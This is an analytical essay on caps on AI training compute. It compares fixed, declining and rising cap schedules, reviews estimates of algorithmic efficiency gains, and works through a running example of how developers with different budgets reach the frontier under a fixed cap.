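# Fixed, declining and rising caps on AI training compute, and who can reach the frontier under each

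## What a compute cap limits, and three meanings of reaching the frontier

A training-compute cap is a legal or treaty limit on how much arithmetic a developer may use to train any one AI model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication. People who propose caps want to keep developers from building AI systems that they consider too dangerous. They chose to limit computation because it can be counted and because more of it tends to produce a more capable model.

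A fixed training cap of 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations) permits a better model each year, at a lower price, because researchers find training methods that need fewer operations and chipmakers sell more operations per dollar. Whoever sets a cap therefore also has to choose a cap schedule, which can hold the number fixed, lower it to cancel these gains, or raise it over time. The schedule affects how many developers can train a model at the frontier, but that number also depends a good deal on what "the frontier" means.

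### Training compute and what it stands for

Training a model means running data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one NVIDIA A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take a single chip more than half a million weeks, so developers spread the work over tens of thousands of chips.

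The case for using this count as a stand-in for capability rests on scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's prediction error (its "loss") falls quite smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped well above chance at 2 × 10²² FLOP, according to the law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Heim and Koessler argue that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Each correlation is loose, and they conclude that compute is only a very crude proxy for risk. For some specialised systems it is hardly a proxy at all. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Pilz, Heim and Brown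 (2023) make this comparison in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* when discussing models that might help someone design a bioweapon.

A cap also has to specify which operations count. After the main run on a large body of data, known as pre-training, developers refine the model on narrower material. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because refinement in 2024 usually added around 1% to the total and rarely more than 14%. A recital of the EU's AI Act instead includes all compute used to improve the model before release. The difference is small for a reporting rule but could matter more for a cap, which has to cover the total to be effective. If only pre-training counted, a developer at the limit could shift operations into the later stages, and Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much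 as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

### A ban above a line, and duties above a line

Several laws already set compute thresholds, but these trigger duties rather than bans, so a developer that complies may still train as large a model as it can afford. Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. California, New York and Illinois set their threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP (Mondaq, *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*). Illinois, whose governor signed its act in July 2026, also requires a yearly outside audit. In California, a developer above the threshold must publish a risk framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, with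 penalties of up to $1 million per violation (Cahill, *AI Legal Watch*, 2026). State laws matter more because President Trump revoked the federal order that had set a 10²⁶ reporting threshold, and Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) confirms that no comprehensive federal law has replaced it.

A cap removes that option. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposes a worldwide ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of computation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to prevent the early creation of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty with specific limits. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would require monitoring of training runs above 10²² FLOP and ban post-training above 10²³ FLOP and any training above 10²⁴ FLOP. But If Anyone Builds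 It's *Article IV*, a draft treaty text with the same 10²² and 10²⁴ thresholds, would let an executive council approve larger runs by a two-thirds vote for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

A brief search of the news up to December 2026 found no jurisdiction that has adopted a training-compute cap. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the political will for their proposal does not yet exist.

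As training becomes more efficient, more models cross a reporting threshold and the regulator's workload grows. Mondaq relays a projection of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, up from a handful in mid-2026. Under a cap, no developer can lawfully cross the line, so more developers gather just below it, with increasingly capable models. Even supporters of thresholds expect a given compute figure to become less meaningful. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has proposed a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for developers with large AI revenues or research budgets. The proposal includes a yearly review and an eventual move to measures of capability, because dangerous models will probably need less compute over time.

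Heim and Koessler's view of compute thresholds implies an objection to caps. They argue that training compute should only be used to pick out models for closer inspection, and that stricter requirements should, all else equal, apply at higher thresholds. A ban is among the strictest possible requirements, yet MIRI would set it at a hundredth of the level at which the three American states begin to require documentation. An advocate of the ban could reply that closer inspection only helps if evaluators can recognise a dangerous model in time, and that the ban is meant for cases where they can't. The two sides disagree about how far to trust evaluations, and choosing between a fixed, declining or rising cap would not resolve that.

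By late 2026, some of the most prominent calls for limits no longer focused on the size of training runs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for legislation to pace frontier AI. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic's chief executive would rather block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety than cap compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the share of a company's compute that goes into capabilities research, at 15% in the version whose costs they estimate. Pachocki's proposal is the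 most like a compute cap, but it restricts the result of training rather than the input, so better algorithms would not loosen it.

### Effective compute and the three schedules

To compare models from different years, one needs a measure that takes in both the operations and the skill with which a developer uses them. Effective compute does this by multiplication:

E = F × A

Here F is the FLOP in the training run and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to the day the cap began, when A = 1. If A rises to 3, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is equivalent to one of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with day-one methods. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than a raw FLOP count, but much harder to measure. The formula simplifies by assuming that every improvement multiplies effective compute by the same factor in small and large runs.

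Money sets the other limit. Write B for a developer's budget for one run, p(t) for the price of one FLOP in year t, and K(t) for the cap in that year. The compute that the developer can actually use is the smaller of what the law allows and what the budget buys:

F(t) = min( K(t), B / p(t) )

The inverse of the price, 1/p(t), is hardware price-performance, the number of FLOP that one dollar buys. The cap K(t) limits a rich developer, which cannot get more compute by spending more. A poor developer is limited by its budget, because B / p(t) is less than K(t), so the cap has no effect on it. As chips get cheaper, B / p(t) grows, and developers that were limited by their budgets become limited by the cap, unless the cap rises too fast for B / p(t) to catch up.

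With K₀ for the cap on day one and r for a yearly growth rate, the three schedules look like this:

| Schedule | The cap in year t | Largest lawful effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | K(t) = K₀ | K₀ × A(t) |
| Declining | K(t) = K₀ / A(t) | K₀ |
| Rising | K(t) = K₀ × (1 + r)^t | K₀ × (1 + r)^t × A(t) |

The right-hand column is the cap multiplied by efficiency. A fixed cap holds training compute steady and lets capability grow as fast as algorithms improve. A declining cap of this form holds capability steady in theory, which makes it the compute version of Pachocki's limit. Unlike the other two schedules, it requires the regulator to estimate A(t), and it does not settle whose efficiency to estimate when developers keep their best methods secret.

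### Three meanings of reaching the frontier

In one sense, a developer reaches the frontier if it can afford a cap-level run, a training run that uses all the FLOP the cap allows at that date. The condition is B ≥ K(t) × p(t), which depends on money and law but not on capability.

The developer may instead match day-one capability, the capability of the best model anyone could have trained at the cap on the day it began. Since A = 1 on that day, the condition is A(t) × F(t) ≥ K₀. This target stays fixed while efficiency improves, so a developer who can't afford a cap-level run can still reach it if algorithms have improved enough to make up for the missing FLOP.

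The most demanding meaning of reaching the frontier is matching the best model that anyone holds, including pre-cap models, which developers may have trained with more FLOP than the cap allows. If E* is the effective compute of the strongest existing model, this requires A(t) × F(t) ≥ E*.

A cap can let more developers reach the frontier in terms of what they may build, yet leave them well behind their rivals. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP run at about $70 million in 2024, so a run at MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ would cost around $700,000 at the same price. A small company could pay that, so on the first day it would have reached the frontier in two senses: it could afford a cap-level run, and it could match day-one capability. But GPT-4's training run had already become the first to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, and by 2026 a handful of models had passed 10²⁶. The company would be a newcomer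 (a developer that held no frontier model when the cap began), with perhaps a hundredth of the training compute that went into the strongest models of the incumbents (the developers that did). The incumbents would keep those models unless the treaty took them away.

### What happens without a cap

Pilz and colleagues provide the standard account of how efficiency spreads capability when no law limits the size of a run. Their model has two steps. A developer invests i dollars in compute; the function f_h converts the dollars into operations, and the function f_a converts the operations into performance:

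performance = f_a( f_h(i) )

Both functions rise with time, f_h because hardware gets cheaper and f_a because algorithms improve. E = F × A is the special case in which better algorithms have the same effect as more operations.

The investment needed to reach a given level of performance therefore falls, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test set, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price. A given investment also buys more performance. This is the performance effect, and it helps everyone, including those who already spend the most.

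Pilz and colleagues illustrate both effects with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget, and a "Capability X" that a model gains once it passes some level of performance. At first, nobody can train such a model. The large investor can after one round of improvement, the mid-sized company after two, and the individual after three. By then, the large investor has models far beyond X. Each improvement helps leaders as well as followers, so old capabilities spread while new ones keep appearing first among the best-funded developers.

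They give reasons why the leader's advantage could shrink and reasons why it could last or grow. Where a task has a natural ceiling, the leader can improve little further and followers catch up. Classifiers, for example, have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and further progress there is worth little. Even then, the leader may still profit from customers who find it costly to switch. But the largest investors do not keep their budgets constant, and AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021. Leading developers also publish less than they did. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. This secrecy can give a developer a private efficiency lead, the factor by which its unpublished methods beat what others can use.

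Followers have ways around this, for instance training on the outputs of leading models or adopting methods that leading companies have already proven. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers trail American ones by 6 to 7 months, and would trail by 13 to 14 months if they could not follow closely. That is one analyst's estimate, but it suggests that a follower's position depends on more than its own budget.

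A cap limits the performance effect for the developers it binds, because they can no longer use cheaper chips to do larger training runs, while developers below the cap still can. Better algorithms still help both groups, unless the cap falls to offset them. The cap in effect imposes a ceiling on tasks that have no ceiling of their own, and whether that ceiling moves depends on the cap's schedule.

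### A running example

Suppose a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP takes effect when a run of that size costs $100 million. Three developers have constant budgets of $1 billion, $100 million and $10 million per run. Algorithmic efficiency triples every year for all three, and each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as many FLOP as the year before. These round numbers are illustrative, not a forecast.

| Budget per run | FLOP the budget buys on day one | Usable FLOP on day one |
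|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10²⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| $100 million | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| $10 million | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |

The cap limits the richest developer to a training run one-tenth the size of the one it could have paid for. If it already owns the chips for the larger run, they form part of a compute overhang, which is existing hardware that the cap keeps out of larger training runs. The $100 million developer can afford a run exactly at the cap, and the $10 million developer can afford one a tenth that size.

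Without the cap, the example follows the pattern that Pilz and colleagues describe. Each dollar buys 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 times as much effective compute every year, for every developer. The $100 million developer needs about 1.6 years to match what the $1 billion developer could train at the start, and the $10 million developer needs about 3.2 years. The richest developer still has 100 times as much effective compute as the poorest at any given time.

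At 2024 prices, $100 million is a fair round figure for the cost of 10²⁶ FLOP. Heim and Koessler's estimate is $70 million, but it assumes what they call a rather optimistic rental price of $1.80 an hour for an NVIDIA H100 chip, and it leaves out staff and all computing beyond the final run. They also cite a doubling of FLOP per dollar every 2.1 years for the graphics chips used in machine learning, which is a factor of 1.39 a year. The tripling of efficiency is more open to dispute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms are worth a doubling of the compute budget every nine months, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. The cap is the same as the three American states' reporting threshold, and a handful of models already exceed it, so the example includes pre-cap models.

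The least realistic assumption is that budgets stay constant. GPT-3 cost $4.6 million, and GPT-4, from the same company three years later, reportedly cost $100 million. Holding budgets constant still separates the effect of the cap from the effect of a spending race, and a developer that multiplies its budget by ten simply moves up one row in the table.

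## How fast training efficiency improves, and for whom

The running example assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year for all three developers. Published estimates of the yearly factor range from about 2 to about 60, largely because researchers measure different things under the same name. It is even less certain that all three developers improve at the same rate, because some developers get far more capability out of a FLOP than others, and some methods help large training runs much more than small ones.

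### Estimates of the yearly gain

The factor of three comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who in 2024 analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. One of them has since reviewed this and later estimates in an Epoch AI newsletter post, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 around the factor of three. The author also accepts the serious objection that the 2024 paper wrongly assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

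Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get round a different problem, which is that most benchmarks (standard test sets) become too easy within a year or two. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, and then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k × ln F + b

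Here k is the capability that a developer gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its methods. Estimating k requires models of different sizes that share a training recipe. Ho and colleagues had enough data on three such families, all from Meta's Llama series and with four models each, and got an average k of 0.168. Among the models that set capability records, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. The factor would be 5 with k from the first Llama family alone, 4 with k from the second, and 20 with k from Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues report a range of 1 to 50, and a wide range is to be expected because the estimate depends on only twelve models.

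*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which Scher wrote for MIRI in December 2025, uses a simpler method on newer models. For each of several score levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, Scher found the first model to reach that level and every later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The slope of a line through these models gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that level. The median fall across the levels is 16-fold, and a weighted mean is 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title.

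Estimates for individual levels range from 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold a year. Grok 3, from the company xAI, was the first model to reach the level with the steepest slope, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less estimated compute. Algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week, so the slope does not reflect algorithmic progress alone. After a reader objected that a few wasteful models like Grok 3 drove the whole result, Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model. The mean fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. His overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

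| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly factor | Stated range | Time for the FLOP needed to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Record-setting models, mostly pre-training | 6 | 1 to 50 | 15 months |
| Epoch AI newsletter, author's guess | All training, including after pre-training | 10 | 2 to 50 | 12 months |
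| Scher | Cheapest model at each score level, 2023–2025 | 16 to 57 | 2 to 200 | 10 to 7 months |

The last column is calculated from the yearly factor. In the running example, the $10 million developer starts with a tenth of the FLOP it needs for day-one capability, so the column also shows how long it would have to wait if chips never got cheaper. The wait is about two years on the oldest estimate and well under a year on the newest.

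### Catching up and moving ahead

Much of the gap between the estimates arises because "algorithmic progress" is used for two different quantities. Scher measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model's capabilities. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best model that anyone could train with a given amount of compute. It is harder to measure because it requires comparison with training runs that nobody has done, such as a very large one using old methods.

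Catching up can be faster because followers can copy proven methods and train their own models on the outputs of stronger ones, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with about 3% as much training compute. The usual count of training compute leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so the saving shows up as a gain in efficiency.

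Distillation does little to push the frontier, however. If the best existing model took 10²⁵ FLOP, distilling it lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, but doesn't give anyone a better model for 10²⁵ FLOP. Ho and colleagues therefore left out models they knew to be distilled, which suits a measure of progress at the frontier. Scher kept them because developers will normally use existing models to train new ones, and added that outsiders cannot reliably tell which models a company distilled. Including them suits a measure of how fast the compute needed for an existing capability falls. Efficiency gains can also be larger at the frontier than below it. If extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, a better algorithm is worth a larger multiple of compute there than it would be lower down.

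In the formula E = F × A, A should therefore grow at different rates for different developers. The catch-up rate applies to a newcomer that wants to match day-one capability, provided that the owners of stronger models let others learn from those models. A developer that already trains at the cap and wants to surpass every existing model has to rely on frontier progress.

Some of Scher's 16- to 57-fold gain is probably not efficiency in either sense. The method selects the model trained with the least compute at each level, so models whose compute has been underestimated tend to set the trend. Newer models may also be better prepared for the benchmarks in the index, several of which test skills that nobody was training for in 2023.

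Reasoning models, which generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, can reach a given score with less training because they do more computation in use. In Scher's own check on the trend, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, came out seven and a half months after the much larger Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. But it used so many more tokens (pieces of text) per answer that it cost more to run. A cap on training compute would not count that cost, so a developer under a cap would still benefit, although its users would pay more to run the model.

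Better data may matter more than better algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improves tenfold a year, the later model should be about a million times as efficient. The Epoch AI post argues that changes in architecture are unlikely to explain that gain, since the two models are not so different, and attributes most of it to cleaner, more targeted and often machine-written training data. It notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. If this is right, developers buy a large part of A, and a company that is not allowed to spend more on a training run can spend the money on data instead.

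### How much developers differ

A developer's private efficiency lead is hard to observe from outside, but one can ask whether some companies consistently get better results than their compute would predict. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and calculated its training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. Then they fitted this regression:

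logit(score) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

The logit, ln(y / (1 − y)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where an extra point is harder to gain. The period term captures progress shared by the whole field. It takes one value for each of three release periods, which last nine to twelve months each. The developer term takes one value for each of ten large developers and each of three groups of smaller ones. The model term is the remainder that the other terms don't explain.

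Each of these terms can be converted into the increase in compute that would have raised the score by the same amount. A term of size d is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(d/β). The estimate of β is 0.789, and the last period's term is 0.692 above the first, so shared progress was equivalent to 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5 times the compute. The middles of those periods are about twenty months apart, so this averages a little more than a tripling each year, close to the old estimate. All of the gain came between the first period and the middle one, whose term is 0.702, so the average does not reflect a steady rate. Among the large developers alone, the shared gain is smaller and indistinguishable from zero in these data.

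The differences between developers are bigger. Nvidia and Microsoft got about 61 times as much out of their compute as a baseline group of small developers, while DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Much of this gap involves small models. Nvidia's Minitron 4B scored 15%, corrected for guessing, with a fiftieth of the compute that Google's Flan UL2 had needed in early 2023, and company-specific methods contributed about as much to that saving as shared progress did. Microsoft's high figure may partly reflect its Phi models, which relied heavily on machine-written data, so some of its apparent company-specific advantage could come from learning from other models, which also speeds up catch-up.

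The 61-fold figure compares Nvidia with small developers, so it does not measure one frontier developer's lead over another. The evidence for the companies at the frontier is much weaker. The coefficients for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI correspond to factors of roughly 9 to 13, but none is statistically significant. Those companies do not publish their training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside website's estimates, and any error in them would distort the efficiency figures. If the website overestimated a model's compute, for example, the company would look less efficient than it is.

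The rankings also depend on which models one compares. Across the full sample, Meta comes out about twice as efficient as DeepSeek. Among the larger half of the big developers' models, however, the coefficients imply that DeepSeek is about seven times as efficient as Meta. DeepSeek also comes out well ahead in a comparison of two individual models. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train and performed at least as well as Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which took 30.8 million hours on better chips.

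Compute efficiency varies nearly as much within a single company as between companies. After accounting for the developer and the date, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. This counts against the idea that a company has a secret recipe it applies to every model. The gap could also reflect models that developers built for something other than MMLU-Pro, and it was 186-fold on a mathematics test. Because the study estimates one fixed effect for each developer, it cannot show whether a developer's lead grows, shrinks or spreads to others over time. It also leaves out reasoning models and unreleased models.

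Compute explained most of the differences at the frontier. Estimated training compute grew about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best-scoring models of the first and last periods, which alone could account for the entire rise in the score. When Mertens and colleagues left out models whose compute had been estimated by outsiders, DeepSeek-V3 became the best model of the last period, and compute was still the largest contributor, adding about twice as much as shared progress.

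A cap would take away that route for every developer it binds. Two companies with cap-level runs have the same F, so any difference between their models has to come from A. The developer and model terms, which now matter little at the top, would then decide which company leads. Ho and colleagues found the ten best models of late 2025, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and others, within about 0.2 units of one another on a scale where the frontier rises by 0.55 a year, or four to five months of progress. That gap reflects both compute and efficiency, so it could widen or narrow if compute were equal.

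### Methods that pay off only in large runs

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt the assumption behind E = F × A that a new method helps small and large runs equally. The researchers tried to explain Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate that efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, they replaced one component at a time with its older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the move to transformers from LSTMs, the older type of network, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

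They trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and about 20 million for LSTMs. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from a factor of 7.9 at an easy loss target to 29 at a harder one. They estimated by extrapolation that at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, switching from LSTMs to transformers improves training efficiency 352-fold. Chinchilla scaling, a later change in how developers divide compute between model size and data, contributes a further factor of 3.7, and the remaining changes a factor of 2.6. Together, these multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88% of the improvement in logarithmic terms.

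At 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, a decade of better algorithms may have improved training efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the gain from better chips. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with the largest budgets have gained most from algorithms.

The LSTM runs stayed below about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 352-fold figure is an extrapolation to a scale more than 100,000 times larger than any LSTM run in the experiment, and a small error in the slope would change it a great deal. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate, a gap that better training data might explain. The Epoch AI post calls the argument plausible but points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better training data than by scale-dependent methods.

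Sanderson and colleagues tested individual methods at two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters, training each version for 50,000 steps. A result above 1 means a method saves compute relative to the plain model of the same size, and below 1 means it uses more.

| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
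| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Those two plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

They class the first three rows as compute-independent, meaning useful at any scale, and the last two as compute-dependent. The attention methods went from harmful to roughly neutral as the model grew, but never produced a gain. The combined benefit of the supposedly compute-independent methods halved when the model doubled in size. If that continued, those methods would favour small developers, but two model sizes, both far below commercial scale, are too few to settle it. The team's stronger evidence comes from earlier publications, from which it estimates that transformers reduced the compute needed 20- to 50-fold, and mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only part of the network for each token, 7- to 11-fold. Josephson,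 a member of the team, estimates in the article *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that perhaps 99% of all historical gains came from compute-dependent methods.

How much this matters under a cap depends on methods that nobody has invented yet. Small developers already use transformers and Chinchilla scaling, so these changes no longer separate them from large developers as they once did. Gundlach and colleagues found no comparable change of slope from the components added to transformers after 2017. Mertens and colleagues found no significant change in the return to compute over their two and a half years of data.

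But suppose that the next method multiplies effective compute by 3 in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and by only 2 in a run of 10²⁵. In the running example, the $100 million developer's lead over the $10 million developer would grow from 10 times the effective compute to 15 times, even if both adopted the same published method at the same time. The $1 billion developer would gain no advantage over the $100 million one, because the cap holds both to runs of the same size. Scale dependence therefore puts developers below the cap further behind those that have reached it.

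### Whether a cap would slow the gains

Researchers need compute to invent and test new methods, so restricting compute could slow the growth of A itself. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Where the original papers gave enough detail, it adds up the FLOP used in the experiments behind each innovation and the speed of the hardware. The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 needed almost no FLOP because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, although some of these needed many chips to test.

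Barnett then found that about half of the innovations would have fit under a limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and about half would have fit under a limit of eight H100 chips. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His limits apply to everything a research group does in some period, or to all the chips it owns, so they are a stricter kind of limit than a cap on each training run. The cap of 10²⁶ FLOP in the running example would hardly affect this sort of research. But the compute used to develop new methods has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median innovation, excluding those that needed almost no compute, would take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. That equals the limit on training in MIRI's draft treaty, though a group could still divide the total among many smaller runs.

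A count of innovations gives the transformer the same weight as a minor change to an optimiser, and it leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and anything that closed companies keep secret. Josephson thinks the largest advances need considerable compute to validate. A researcher who worked on GPT-4.5 has said that many ideas that look good at small scale fail at large scale. Josephson also reports a reply from Tom Davidson, who argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few groups can afford the largest runs. Barnett's figure for the transformer supports Davidson, at least on the compute needed for the original discovery. Barnett adds that scarce compute might push researchers towards methods that need less of it, which would make his estimates of the slowdown too high.

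A cap on single runs also leaves the $1 billion developer with nine-tenths of its budget, which it could spend on experiments below the cap, while the $10 million developer has no surplus. These experiments might speed up the larger developer's research, and if it kept the results secret, its private efficiency lead would grow.

Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute, including legal ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially. This is compatible with Barnett's seemingly opposite conclusion, because Barnett counts what it takes to invent a method, while Gundlach and colleagues consider how much a method helps once developers use it in ever larger runs. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept growing after 2017 without further invention, because training runs grew. A fixed cap would end that source of improvement for developers at the limit, even if researchers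 kept publishing new methods at the same pace.

Ho and colleagues estimate that if training compute were held constant, better methods would still raise capability by about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), a little over half the recent pace. They derived this from years when compute was growing quickly, and they assumed that a method's benefit doesn't depend on scale. If it does, some of the 0.3 came from larger runs, and progress under a fixed cap would be slower than they estimate.

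## A fixed cap: more developers reach it each year

Under a fixed cap, the permitted FLOP stay at K₀ while chips and algorithms keep improving. Write h for the yearly gain in hardware price-performance, a for the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, and P₀ for the price of a cap-level run on the day the cap begins. After t years:

price of a cap-level run = P₀ / h^t

price of day-one capability = P₀ / (h × a)^t

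best permitted effective compute = K₀ × a^t

A training run at the cap always takes the same number of operations, so its price falls only as chips get cheaper. Matching the best model permitted when the cap took effect also takes fewer operations each year, so the price of doing that falls much faster. The best permitted model also keeps improving, even though the cap stays the same.

### Solving the running example

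With h = 1.4, a = 3 and P₀ = $100 million, the three formulas give these values:

| Years after the cap begins | Price of a cap-level run | Price of day-one capability | Best permitted effective compute (day one = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | 1 |
| 1 | $71 million | $24 million | 3 |
| 2 | $51 million | $5.7 million | 9 |
| 3 | $36 million | $1.3 million | 27 |
| 5 | $19 million | $77,000 | 243 |
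| 7 | $9.5 million | $4,300 | 2,187 |

Nobody should take the $4,300 literally, since no trend this steep is sure to last seven years. The early rows matter more. The $10 million developer has to wait until each price has fallen tenfold:

day-one capability: 4.2^t = 10, so t = ln 10 / ln 4.2 = 2.303 / 1.435 = 1.6 years

cap-level run: 1.4^t = 10, so t = ln 10 / ln 1.4 = 2.303 / 0.336 = 6.8 years

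When a developer that at first can't afford a cap-level training run matches day-one capability, the developers at the cap have already reached 5.8 times as much effective compute. By the time it can afford a cap-level run, the best permitted model has about 1,800 times the effective compute of day one.

Faster algorithmic progress shortens the wait for day-one capability but not the wait for a cap-level run. The wait for day-one capability is 2.2 years if efficiency doubles each year instead of tripling, 1.1 years if it grows sixfold, and about nine months if it grows 16-fold, the median in Scher's estimate of catch-up progress. The wait for a cap-level run is 6.8 years in every case, because its formula does not include the yearly efficiency gain, *a*.

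Both waits depend on the starting price, which is uncertain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites a figure of $41 million for GPT-4's training run from Epoch AI's database, less than half the $100 million usually reported. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) cites an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the same run. At $41 million for that much compute, 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost $205 million, or about $105 million after two more years of hardware gains, close to the example's figure. If GPT-4 cost $100 million, the price after those gains would be $255 million, and the $10 million developer would wait 2.3 years for day-one capability and 9.6 years for a cap-level run.

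The cap does not make day-one capability cheaper. After the first improvement, matching that capability takes fewer operations than the cap allows, so the $10 million developer would need the same 1.6 years without a cap. The cap does reduce the $1 billion developer's lead over the $10 million developer, which would stay at a hundredfold without it but is tenfold on day one and disappears after 6.8 years. The common claim that a fixed cap lets more developers in is therefore right about cap-level runs, although the process is slow, but misleading about day-one capability.

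How many developers reach the cap depends on how many there are at each budget level. Suppose there are ten times as many developers at each tenfold lower budget. Each year, the number that can afford a cap-level run would then grow by 40%, and the number that can match the capability such a run had on the cap's first day would grow 4.2-fold.

### What money still buys at the cap

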